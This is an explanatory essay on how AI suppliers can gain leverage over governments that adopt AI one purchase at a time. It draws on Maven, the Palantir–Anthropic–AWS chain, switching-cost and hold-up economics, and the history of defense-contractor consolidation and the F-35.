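# Supplier power when governments hand state functions to AI piece by piece

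## What does it mean to hand government work to AI piece by piece?

Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy other software, for one office and one task at a time. A benefits agency buys a system that sorts claims, a military command buys one that finds vehicles in drone video, and a ministry buys one that drafts replies to letters. Piecemeal delegation is the transfer of state functions to AI systems through many separate purchases like these, without any single decision to hand over government. Private firms supply nearly all of the systems, so most purchases also give a company a role in the work of the state. Long before AI, economists and defense officials were asking whether such a role can grow into lasting power over the state. The answer depends a good deal on which company has which role.

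### One chain of supply

In November 2024 Palantir, a US data-analytics firm, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. The software ran on servers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. An analyst using it relied on three firms, because Anthropic controlled the model, Palantir the software and AWS the servers.

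Anthropic was the model developer. It trains the model, decides when a new version replaces an old one, shapes what the model will refuse to do, and writes the usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the model for. AWS was the cloud host and owned the machines. The machines are a bottleneck for secret work because only "a limited number of companies", including Palantir and AWS, had the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation for handling classified data. A developer without an accredited partner could not reach the users who do this work. Palantir supplied the analytics platform, which connects a model to the agency's own data and displays the results.

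The remaining kind of supplier is the integrator, the firm that connects everyone's products with the systems an agency already has. Palantir does this too, for the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An integrator has power over an agency largely because it knows how the parts fit together and what would break if one were removed.

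Some of these positions are more secure than others. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on the classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language abilities from then on. In 2026, after a dispute over usage rules, the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. That same year, it moved to make the Palantir platform that Claude ran in permanent.

### Many purchases and no handover

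If a country deliberately handed its government to an AI, a statute or constitutional amendment would name the system, list its powers and set a starting date, and people could campaign against it. The closest example so far is probably Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama in September 2025 presented Diella, a virtual assistant that the state's IT agency had built with Microsoft, as the minister for public procurement. But the president's decree left Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister.

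Maven is an example of the other route. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to have software detect and tag objects in surveillance video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. More data feeds followed, then an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, then language models that help analysts work out possible courses of action. By September 2026, the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Each addition had its own justification, but it is hard to point to one decision that covered the whole change from labeling video to ranking strike options. This loose structure seems to have helped the project grow. Emelia Probasco, a defense analyst at Georgetown University, argued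 in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven would not have grown as it did under the structure of a formal program.

If that pattern spread across a whole government, the result could be AI stewardship, in which AI systems carry out most of the work of governing a society. Nobody would need to vote for it, because each purchase is judged only on whether the tool does a particular job better than the present method. Often it does. The old method then disappears as staff move on and offices switch off the old systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Results in war may differ, but a command that has cut its staff that far cannot restore the old arrangement in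 a week. The next office then receives much of its incoming work from an AI system, so buying another one seems like the natural step.

There are decent reasons to doubt that piecemeal delegation leads all the way to stewardship. A government that delegates one piece at a time can also take pieces back one at a time, which would be far harder after a wholesale handover. Buying from rival firms spreads power among them. Legislatures also vote on the funding, so "nobody voted for it" can only mean that nobody voted on the total. The worry applies mainly where the pieces have become hard to remove, and there it matters what kind of power the supplier has.

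### Revenue, influence, leverage and capture

Arguments about technology firms and the state tend to run four different things together.

| | Test |
|---|---|
| Revenue | How much does the government pay the firm? |
| Lobbying influence | Would officials still listen to the firm if it sold them nothing? |
| Leverage | Would the government change a decision because the firm might withhold, alter or reprice its product? |
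| Capture | Do public decisions regularly serve the firm where the public's interest points the other way? |

A company can sell the army a large amount of office furniture and still have no leverage, because the army could buy from any other furniture maker. Influence is different from both sales and leverage. When Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, discussed Maven with DefenseScoop, she pointed out that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the US vice president. That tie may well matter, but it would remain even if the government cancelled every Palantir contract, so it isn't evidence of leverage.

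*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists five ways in which a commercial supplier's product can give it influence over military decisions without any formal authority. The supplier can write restrictions into the model or the terms of service, change the model's behavior with an update, or suspend, narrow or reprice access. It can also keep the customer from seeing why the model gave or refused an answer. Finally, the customer's staff may come to expect only what the product does well. Only control over access is leverage in the strict sense, along with any threat to impose restrictions or change the model. The last two work without any threat, and possibly without anyone at the supplier noticing. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual and promotes their own system design, so the list describes what could happen without showing how often it does. Their point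 still holds that a supplier need not make a threat, because the possibility of withdrawal already changes the bargaining.

Leverage and capture can also occur separately. A firm might use its leverage once, over a single contract term, and even use it to defend a limit that most citizens support. Capture is lasting, and a firm could achieve it by lobbying alone.

### The line around inherently governmental functions

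US policy has long reserved some work for public employees. Circular A-76, which the White House budget office first issued in 1966, governs when agencies may buy services from private firms. It excludes "inherently governmental" activities, which are so closely tied to the public interest that government personnel must perform them. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the same budget office, set out two tests for these functions in Policy Letter 11-01. Some functions, such as commanding troops or determining foreign policy, qualify by their nature because they exercise the sovereign power of the United States. Others qualify because whoever does the work has the discretion to commit the government to one of several courses of action, without existing policy to narrow the choice or an official to oversee it. Contractors may do work "closely associated" with inherently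 governmental functions, such as helping to prepare a budget or drawing up policy options, but under closer supervision than for ordinary services.

Under the policy letter, a contractor may develop options as long as it does not choose the overall course and an official can override it. Officials wrote that rule with contractors' staff in mind, but software meets it almost too easily. A program that drafts, ranks or recommends has no authority to decide anything, and an official signs at the end, so the function formally remains with government.

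In a Maven strike, a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and gives the order. The companies behind the Claude chain promised to help officials "while preserving their decision-making authorities", and formally officials do keep that authority. But an official may see only the options the software has listed, may be unable to find out why others were dropped, and may lack the time and staff to work up an alternative. Wei and Shu describe this as keeping a human "nominally in the loop" while someone else sets the choices. The function has crossed the line once officials can no longer use, in practice, the power to override that the rules give them.

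It is much harder to say how often this happens. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. The pace alone does not show that reviewers were approving targets with little scrutiny, since many officers work in parallel. Judging that would require knowing how many minutes reviewers spent on each target and what share they rejected. There is also a serious argument that the software leaves people more room for judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it.

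Civilian agencies face the same difficulty. The Biden administration required extra disclosure for AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the category to "high-impact" AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) tracked uses from one year to the next and found that 85 percent of those with the old label received the new one. Thirty-two did not, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. One group of downgraded systems helps FBI field offices sort incoming threats. An agent still decides what to do about each threat, but the sorting affects which one the agent reads first. FedScoop reported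 that several agencies edited their inventories around an April 2026 deadline for managing the risks of high-impact AI, in some cases removing the high-impact label.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

The best count for civilian administration is the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, compiles each year. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings used a larger total for 2024 and put the growth at 69 percent, rather than the 105 percent these figures imply, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Brookings also counted 445 high-impact uses.

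The inventory also leaves out a lot, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Department of Defense and does not require other agencies to itemize AI that comes with off-the-shelf commercial products. The list does give some idea of who builds the systems. Most entries give no details of their development, but among those that do, Brookings found contractors involved in 72 percent of the uses in full deployment. For projects not yet deployed, the split between contractors and in-house teams was roughly even. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or they may be able to build a prototype but then need a firm to make it work at scale. Brookings left both explanations open, but the second would make piecemeal delegation a source of supplier power.

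Defense has moved faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide service that first offered Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, counted 80,000 AI users in the department that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. By the end of August there were 1.7 million, in a workforce of about 3 million, and the department was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Fortune (2026). Staff had also built AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 100,000 agents by April, and the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, reported hundreds of thousands within the first six months. The user totals appear to include anyone who has ever used the service, so they may greatly overstate how many people depend on it. In June Fortune (2026)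 observed that the quality of the resulting work was still an open question.

There is no comparable count for planning. The US military does its AI-assisted planning largely through Maven, whose listed functions include "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution". NATO has bought a version of Maven for its own command. In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office to use AI in drafting and revising the country's laws.

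By Harper's account, Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of September, which means it would have its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Burger called this "as permanent a position as a program can get" in the department. In late September Harper still described the change as an order with a deadline, but the money was already in the Pentagon's plans. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the budget line for Maven and related command software rose from $103 million in fiscal 2025 to $240 million in 2026, and that the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for 2027, including over $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. The Pentagon plans to ask for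 more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

By contrast, a separate request in the same budget seeks $46 billion for what the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists as a "sovereign AI arsenal". A senior Pentagon official has described the program as data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. The government would then own the machines, the part of the chain that AWS supplied in 2024, but it could still depend on a supplier for the platform. Feinberg's memo raised the possibility of placing Maven permanently under the office in charge of CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors and weapons in one network. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that what would matter most was whether Palantir's product became the platform on which all the others run, which "would lock them in for a decade."

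## How does a supplier gain leverage over a government?

The lock-in that a former official foresaw for Maven could happen even with an honest supplier and a careful buyer. A firm can win a contract in open competition, at a fair price, and still gain an advantage from it that none of its rivals has. Economists began to explain how this happens in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with private buyers in mind. Much of what they found also applies to governments, and some of it favors the government.

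### Switching costs and the cheap first contract

A buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment it has already made for its current one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives equipment, learning to use a product and setting up a relationship as examples. A government agency would probably also have to pay to move its records and to run two systems side by side until the new one works.

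In their basic model, two identical firms compete for one buyer over two periods, and neither can promise in advance what it will charge in the second. Let c be the cost of serving the buyer for one period and s the switching cost. In the second period the rival offers to do the work for c, but switching would cost the buyer another s. The incumbent can therefore charge just under c + s, provided the service is worth that much to the buyer. Both firms foresee that the winner of the first period will earn this extra s, so each will give up as much as s to win it, and competition pushes the first-period price down to c − s. Over the two periods the buyer pays 2c, the same as if switching cost nothing.

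Suppose an agency buys a claims-sorting system on four-year terms. Several firms could supply it for $10 million a year, and changing supplier costs $24 million. At renewal, a rival asks $40 million for the term, but switching would bring the agency's total to $64 million. The incumbent can therefore charge up to $64 million, or $16 million a year. Bidders who foresee this extra $24 million lower their first bids by the same amount to win the contract, so they bid $16 million for the first four years, or $4 million a year.

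| Switching cost | First term, per year | Second term, per year | Total over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| $24 million | $4 million | $16 million | $80 million |
| $40 million | $0 | $20 million | $80 million |
| $60 million | $0 | $25 million | $100 million |

The theory therefore predicts near-free entry offers when switching costs are high. Farrell and Klemperer see nothing predatory in such prices, and compare them to the gifts banks offer people for opening an account. The one-dollar deals that AI developers have offered US agencies fit this prediction, although a firm may have other reasons to give its product away. In the last row of the table, competition fails to protect the agency. Bidders would have to pay the agency to take their product in order to hand back the full $60 million. If they won't go below a price of zero, the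 winner keeps $20 million.

Many contracts run well past a second term, which narrows the gap between the first price and later ones. A rival bidding at renewal expects to be the incumbent afterwards, so it too will bid below cost. Suppose every firm values a dollar in the next term at 75 cents now, to allow for the delay and the chance that the program ends. Under Farrell and Klemperer's formula for a long series of renewals, the first bid in the example would be $5.5 million a year and every later price $11.5 million. The markup would be only 15 percent, yet leaving would still cost the agency $24 million. A modest renewal price is therefore weak evidence that an agency can easily change suppliers.

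The incumbent can also use its advantage to get concessions other than money. With two terms, the agency would give up as much as $24 million at renewal to avoid switching suppliers. The supplier could keep its price at $10 million a year and instead ask for concessions such as weaker audit rights or a favorable reading of a rule. Competition for the first contract can return the money to the agency but can't undo this influence, which has no price in the contract. Even if every bidder guessed what the influence was worth and lowered its bid to match, the agency would get the savings while the public lived with the changed decision.

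The two-term example also ignores interest, which makes the sums neater. A supplier that valued a second-term dollar at 80 cents would give up only $19.2 million to win the first term. It would bid $5.2 million a year, and the agency would pay $84.8 million in all. An agency that discounted the future at the same rate would be no worse off. But governments can often borrow more cheaply than firms, so the later payments matter more to them.

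Short budget horizons may do more harm. In the simplest case they make no difference, because the bidders look ahead and offer the agency a discount whether or not it understands why. They matter when the bidders' later costs differ. Suppose both firms can do the work for $10 million a year in the first term, but one of them will need $12 million a year in the second. If the lower-cost firm wins, its rival at renewal is the higher-cost firm, so it can charge $18 million a year. The higher-cost firm could charge only $16 million at renewal if it won, and could afford to bid as low as $6 million a year for the first term. An agency that looks only at the current budget will accept a bid of just under $6 million a year from the lower-cost firm and pay about $96 million over eight years. An agency that compares eight-year totals can get the same firm to bid $4 million a year, and pays $88 million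 in total.

A low initial price also encourages the agency to use the product for work that would not justify the full cost, and by renewal that work may depend on the product too. By then, the official who signed the first contract has taken credit for the savings, and a successor has to pay the higher price.

Finally, some entrants value influence for its own sake. A firm that expected working inside the agency to bring it $16 million in other benefits, such as a say in the government's technical standards, would work for free for the first four years even with a switching cost of $24 million.

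### Hold-up and the gaps in the contract

A government can't fully protect itself by fixing the renewal terms in the first contract, because nobody can write a contract that covers every future price and quality of a complicated service. If sellers could commit themselves to all of these, switching costs would give them no market power. Williamson (2009) argued in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that all complex contracts have gaps because people try to be rational but can foresee only so much. The gaps do little harm when the buyer can easily get the same thing elsewhere. They become dangerous when buyer and seller have made investments that are worth much less outside the relationship, and something unexpected then raises the stakes.

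Many firms may compete for the first contract, but those investments leave the winner in control of assets specific to the job, so its rivals no longer compete on equal terms in the next round. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this the "fundamental transformation".

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how one side can use the other's investment against it. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim hard times and demand a price only slightly above $3,500. The printer has no better offer, so the publisher can hold it up for almost $2,000 a day.

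The printer can also exploit the publisher. If the publisher has no other press quickly available, the printer can report breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. A valid contract may not help much. Even an illegal threat to remove the press is believable, because a newspaper can lose a great deal in the days it takes to get a court order.

This may be why, as Klein and colleagues observed, newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. A book can wait, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. Government functions also differ in how long they can wait. A ministry can wait a month for software that summarizes letters from the public, but an agency that pays benefits every week cannot miss a payment. The $24 million in the earlier example is the cost of an orderly exit with notice. If a supplier suddenly withdrew from a function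 that cannot stop, the cost could be far higher, which would give the supplier correspondingly more leverage.

Much of the damage can occur without anyone making a threat. A publisher may pay for a standby press it would not otherwise want, or avoid investing in anything that ties it to one printer. Similarly, an agency may pay to keep its old system running as insurance.

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked who gets to decide when a contract has a gap. They called this right residual control, and in their model it belongs to whoever owns the facility. A prison manager, for example, can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality, and the contract covers neither. A contractor who owns the prison can make the cuts without asking, but he has to negotiate with the government to get paid for an improvement, and the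 two split the gain equally. A public employee needs approval for both, and the government can replace him and keep part of the benefit of his ideas.

The table shows the share of each effect that the manager takes into account when deciding how hard to work on it. The symbol λ runs from 0, for an employee the government can replace without loss, to 1, for one it cannot replace at all.

| | Costs saved | Harm to quality from the cuts | Improvements in quality |
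|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private contractor | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Public employee | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

The contractor cuts costs too far because someone else bears the harm, while the employee does too little to cut costs or improve quality. In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse.

Hart and colleagues applied the argument to American prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. The contracts were often detailed. One in Nashville required the operator to win accreditation from a professional body with 463 standards, covering things like the calories in meals and the time between them. But the contract hardly limited the use of force, since it let guards use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's rules and orders. It also left the operator a lot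 of freedom to save money on staff.

The results of private prisons were mixed. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries, against 21 and 51 at the public ones, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still rated all three highly and warned that they might record incidents differently. At an immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the contractor ESMOR could hire former warehouse guards without breaking its contract. It did break the contract's training requirements, which the immigration service failed to enforce. When a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, however, favored the private one. Hart and colleagues acknowledged that there was no systematic evidence, so the prison cases illustrate the theory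 but are weak tests of it.

A contract for an AI system might not specify when the developer may replace the model, or how the model should treat a kind of case that nobody thought of. Buying the hardware does not necessarily settle these questions. Hart and colleagues noted that the right to use a facility may matter more than title to the building. A government that owns its data centers, as the Pentagon plans to, could still leave residual control with the firm that runs them or the developer that controls the model.

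The same model favors private firms for some government work, such as garbage collection, where cutting corners does little damage. It also favors them for weapons, because a buyer can test a weapon against stated requirements and badly needs the innovation that private firms provide.

If a private firm had run the State Department under a contract that set a policy for each country, the government would have had to pay the firm to change course when Russia renounced communism. In principle, bidders could pay in advance for the chance to make such demands, but there may be no firm rich enough to do so. The same difficulty arises in the last row of the price table above, where bidders would have to pay the agency. Governments also keep control of their armed forces because they can dismiss a general as soon as they suspect treason. With a private army, they would have to wait for a clear breach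 of contract, which might come too late.

Government AI seems to have features of both groups. Innovation matters a great deal, as it does in weapons, and the buyer can test the results of a narrow task such as finding vehicles in video. But as AI systems take on more administration and planning, the job becomes more like foreign policy, and it gets harder to specify in advance what the supplier must do.

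### What the supplier knows

Even a buyer with a good contract may not know what it should pay. *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1993) applies principal-agent theory to natural monopolies such as military contractors and utilities. In this theory, a principal, here the government, has to pay an agent who knows more than the government does.

A supplier can profit from knowing its costs when the government doesn't. Suppose a service costs its only supplier either $6 million or $10 million a year, with equal odds, and only the supplier knows which. If the government offers $10 million, it always gets the service, but a low-cost supplier keeps $4 million because of its private knowledge. Economists call this an information rent. If the government offers $6 million, it pays no rent, but half the time the supplier will refuse.

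The better offer depends on how much the government needs the service. If the service is worth $14 million a year, the two offers are equally good, because a sure gain of $4 million equals, on average, an even chance of gaining $8 million. If the service is worth more than that, the government does better to pay the higher price, because a refusal does more harm when the function is more essential.

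The government could instead inspect the supplier's books and reimburse its costs, but then the supplier would have no reason to save. A fixed price encourages saving but lets the supplier keep the rent. The usual solution in this theory is to offer a choice of contracts. A firm that knows its costs are low will take a fixed price, while a firm with high costs will prefer a contract that reimburses part of its spending. According to Hart and colleagues' summary, Laffont and Tirole found that stronger incentives to save can lower quality along with costs. A fixed price is therefore risky when the government cannot tell good work from bad.

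Rival bids help by giving the government some idea of what the work should cost. At renewal, though, the incumbent knows the job from the inside, unlike its rivals, and may know better than the agency what changing suppliers would involve. An agency that believes leaving would cost $40 million, when the true figure is $24 million, will pay up to $20 million a year to stay instead of $16 million. A rival could correct the error by offering to handle the move at a fixed price, if it knew enough about the agency's systems to quote one.

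### Why separate purchases add up

So far the agency has bought one system, but under piecemeal delegation a government buys many, and they start to exchange data. A benefits system may take addresses from the tax system, for example, and send doubtful claims to a fraud detection system. Suppose each function costs $24 million to move, as before, and each link between two functions adds $2 million. If every function is linked to every other, n functions have n(n − 1)/2 links, and moving all of them costs 24n + n(n − 1) million dollars.

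| Functions | Links | Cost of moving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $24 million |
| 10 | 45 | $330 million |
| 20 | 190 | $860 million |

The twentieth purchase adds $62 million to the total: $24 million for the function itself and $38 million for its links to the other nineteen. The department buying it counts only the $24 million, because it sees the system as its own and the links as shared. If all twenty departments do the same, their estimates add up to $480 million, a little over half of what the government would have to spend, even though each purchase may have been sensible by the department's own figures.

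The example exaggerates the cost of moving if most systems have little to do with each other. With only three links per function, moving all twenty functions would cost $540 million, and the total would grow roughly in proportion to the number of functions. How closely the systems connect therefore matters more than how many contracts there are. Much of the purpose of an analytics platform such as Maven is to connect them.

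Links also make it harder to take functions back one at a time, which is supposed to be the safeguard in piecemeal delegation. To move one of the twenty functions, a government must redo its links to the other nineteen, which raises the cost of leaving from $24 million to $62 million. At renewal, the incumbent could charge up to $25.5 million a year for a service that a rival would provide for $10 million. Moving all twenty functions in turn is probably safer than moving them all at once, but it would cost $1.24 billion if officials have to rebuild every link twice, once when each end moves.

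Competition also suffers when buyers find it costly to deal with several suppliers. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a newcomer with one good product may then have to offer the full range before anyone will switch. A small firm with a better fraud detector could lose to a supplier whose mediocre detector already connects to the agency's other systems. The agency's choice may still be reasonable, because connecting a new product costs money and the existing links save work. A government that refused to link its systems could leave its supplier more easily, but it would lose much of the benefit it was paying for.

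### The government's side of the bargain

The main theoretical counterargument is that the supplier also depends on the government. The government may be the only customer for what the supplier has built, and it writes the law and can do the work itself.

In the printing example, the publisher could also squeeze the printer. A firm that has hired staff with security clearances and adapted its software to one ministry's rules cannot easily sell those investments to anyone else, so the ministry can threaten to leave the firm with the loss. That threat is strong against a firm that makes equipment for one army, but much weaker against a model developer that sells the same model to businesses around the world.

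Large buyers can also protect themselves before a dispute begins, either by switching now and then to keep a second supplier in business or by announcing that they will ignore switching costs when they compare bids. If the agency in the first example could bind itself to take the lowest bid, whatever the cost of moving, the renewal price would fall from $16 million a year to $10 million. The first bids would rise from $4 million to $10 million, so the agency would still pay $80 million in all. But it would gain independence, because the incumbent could no longer exploit the cost of leaving. The promise is hard to keep, though, because when a rival is only slightly cheaper, an official can save nearly $24 million by breaking it.

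When US government agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s, they tended to choose the vendor they already had. The economist Greenstein, cited by Farrell and Klemperer, found that this held even after he allowed for other reasons why that vendor might have suited them. But he also described how agencies used their purchasing rules to force vendors to make their machines compatible with those of rivals, which suggests that a large buyer can resist an incumbent's advantage.

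More drastically, a government can pass laws that forbid a supplier to withdraw, cap its prices or change the ownership rules. Klein and colleagues pointed out that investors are wary of countries whose governments behave opportunistically. In the next round of bidding, suppliers that expect the government to rewrite its deals will ask for more money at the start, invest less in anything made especially for it, or not bid. The government could then have fewer alternatives to the firm it was trying to control.

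Building the system in-house removes the outside supplier, and Klein and colleagues emphasized this kind of ownership as the remedy. An owner can fire an employee who neglects the system, but may have to sue a contractor who does. But hold-up can survive inside the government if only one employee knows how the system works. Public managers also have weaker incentives to innovate, and Hart and colleagues warn that politicians may keep work in-house to reward supporters with jobs. Corruption tends to push politicians toward contracting out, because a firm expecting a profitable contract can pay a larger bribe.

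A government's ability to build a service itself limits what a supplier can charge, even if the government never uses that ability. Suppose the agency in the first example had no rival supplier to turn to, but could do the work itself for $14 million a year after spending $24 million to move. The incumbent could not charge more than $20 million. Without that ability, the only limit would be what the service was worth to the agency.

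These powers belong mostly to the state as a whole, and many take months or years to use. An individual office, however, depends on the supplier to meet its own deadlines. A legislature may be able to compel a supplier to keep working, or pay for a replacement, but an official who has to send out benefits on Friday may well accept the supplier's terms to meet that deadline.

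## What happened when armed forces came to depend on a few contractors?

Governments have bought weapons from private firms for much longer than they have bought AI. The conditions are close to those in the theory because there are few sellers, programs last for decades, and makers understand the equipment better than its owners do. The American record is especially detailed because Congress has its auditors review the largest programs every year.

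### From 51 contractors to five

At a 1993 dinner later known as the Last Supper, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry urged defense executives to merge their companies, because budget cuts after the Cold War would leave too little work for them all. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, the firms that hold contracts directly with the government, fell during the 1990s from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

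| | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The entire decline in the number of missile and aircraft contractors had happened by 1998. Such counts can miss new entrants. The number of contractors for expendable rockets fell from six to two, but that count leaves out SpaceX, which was launching military satellites on reusable rockets by 2020.

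Even after the drop from 51 to five, most Pentagon contract spending still went to other firms. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculated that the five largest contractors' share rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000. It was down to 23.8 percent in 2010 and back at 30.2 percent in 2016. Many companies compete to supply food or maintain buildings, but far fewer compete to supply big weapons. The Pentagon awarded about half of its contract dollars competitively in fiscal 2020, but for aircraft, ships, vehicles and similar equipment the share has historically been between 15 and 40 percent.

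It is unclear how much the dinner mattered. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the common belief that the industry would not have consolidated without it, and argues that this belief puts too much blame on specific decisions. The Pentagon's own explanation includes falling budgets, cheap credit and long gaps between new programs, which drive losing bidders out of the market. The government also opposed some mergers. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, stopped Lockheed Martin from combining with Northrop Grumman. In 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued, as the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* recounts.

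### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

One would expect fewer sellers to charge more, but this is hard to test by comparing prices before and after the 1990s, because budgets and technology changed too. Carril and Duggan instead compared products within the same merger, since a merger affects some products much more than others. Before Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, Lockheed had 21.6 percent of Pentagon spending on guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so the merger removed a real competitor. In the category the Pentagon calls weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent and Lockheed only 0.02 percent, so the merger barely changed competition.

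Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares and runs from near 0 to 1 for a monopoly. If firms with shares a and b merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. They calculated this predicted rise for four large mergers in each of 97 product markets. It was about 0.02 for missiles and less than 0.0001 for weapons. They used the predicted rise to isolate the part of the change in concentration that the mergers had caused. They then used 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal 1985 to 2001 to study how contracts changed in the markets that the mergers affected most.

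Competition fell as contractors merged, and the form of contracts changed. A merger between two firms with 10 percent of a market each would raise the index of market concentration by 0.02. It would also raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by an estimated 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The share of money in cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the firm's costs and add a fee, would rise by an estimated 5.1 points, from an average of about 15 percent. Under such contracts, the government bears much of the risk of an overrun.

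The proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman was blocked, and the same pattern did not appear in the markets where the two firms overlapped. If the pattern arose because firms merged in markets where competition was already fading, it should have appeared in those markets too.

Surprisingly, Carril and Duggan found no clear evidence that concentration raised costs. Spending in the markets that became more concentrated fell relative to spending in the others, though the estimate is imprecise. Changes to signed contracts, which are often expensive, became less common. Across 194 major weapons programs, costs at the merged firms were 1 to 2 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

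Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed Martin got about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government, and a firm that dependent would risk future contracts by overcharging on one program. The mergers may also have made the firms more efficient. But the data contain no unit prices for most purchases and no good measure of quality, so they would not show it if a contractor kept its price but did less testing. Rivals of the merged firms may have raised their prices too, which would hide an effect in the comparison of major programs. Carril and Duggan also say they could not test whether concentration made capture more likely.

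There is therefore good evidence that a few firms came to dominate the market, but little that the public paid more as a result. The study also can't settle the question of cost, because its data end in September 2001, the month before Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter. Most of a fighter's cost comes in the decades after delivery, when the government may have only one firm to turn to.

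### What the Pentagon did not buy with the F-35

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon cut thousands of the staff who managed its purchases. Eric Fick, the general in charge of the F-35, later told Congress that the Pentagon no longer had the expertise to do what it had done internally for decades, according to Acquisition Talk's *A plea from the F-35 program manager* (2022). It therefore gave the contractor, Lockheed Martin, "total system performance responsibility", which left the company to manage the aircraft with less government oversight. The government bought the jets without many of the technical data rights, which are the legal rights to the designs, code and manuals needed to repair or change a system or rebid the work. POGO's *Has the Pentagon Learned from the F-35 Debacle* says this was deliberate.

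A buyer in that position owns the aircraft but cannot fully maintain it. Military mechanics may lack repair instructions, and the government can't give those instructions to a rival firm and ask for a bid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned about this in 2014 and recommended that the program write a long-term intellectual property strategy. The program released one in July 2025.

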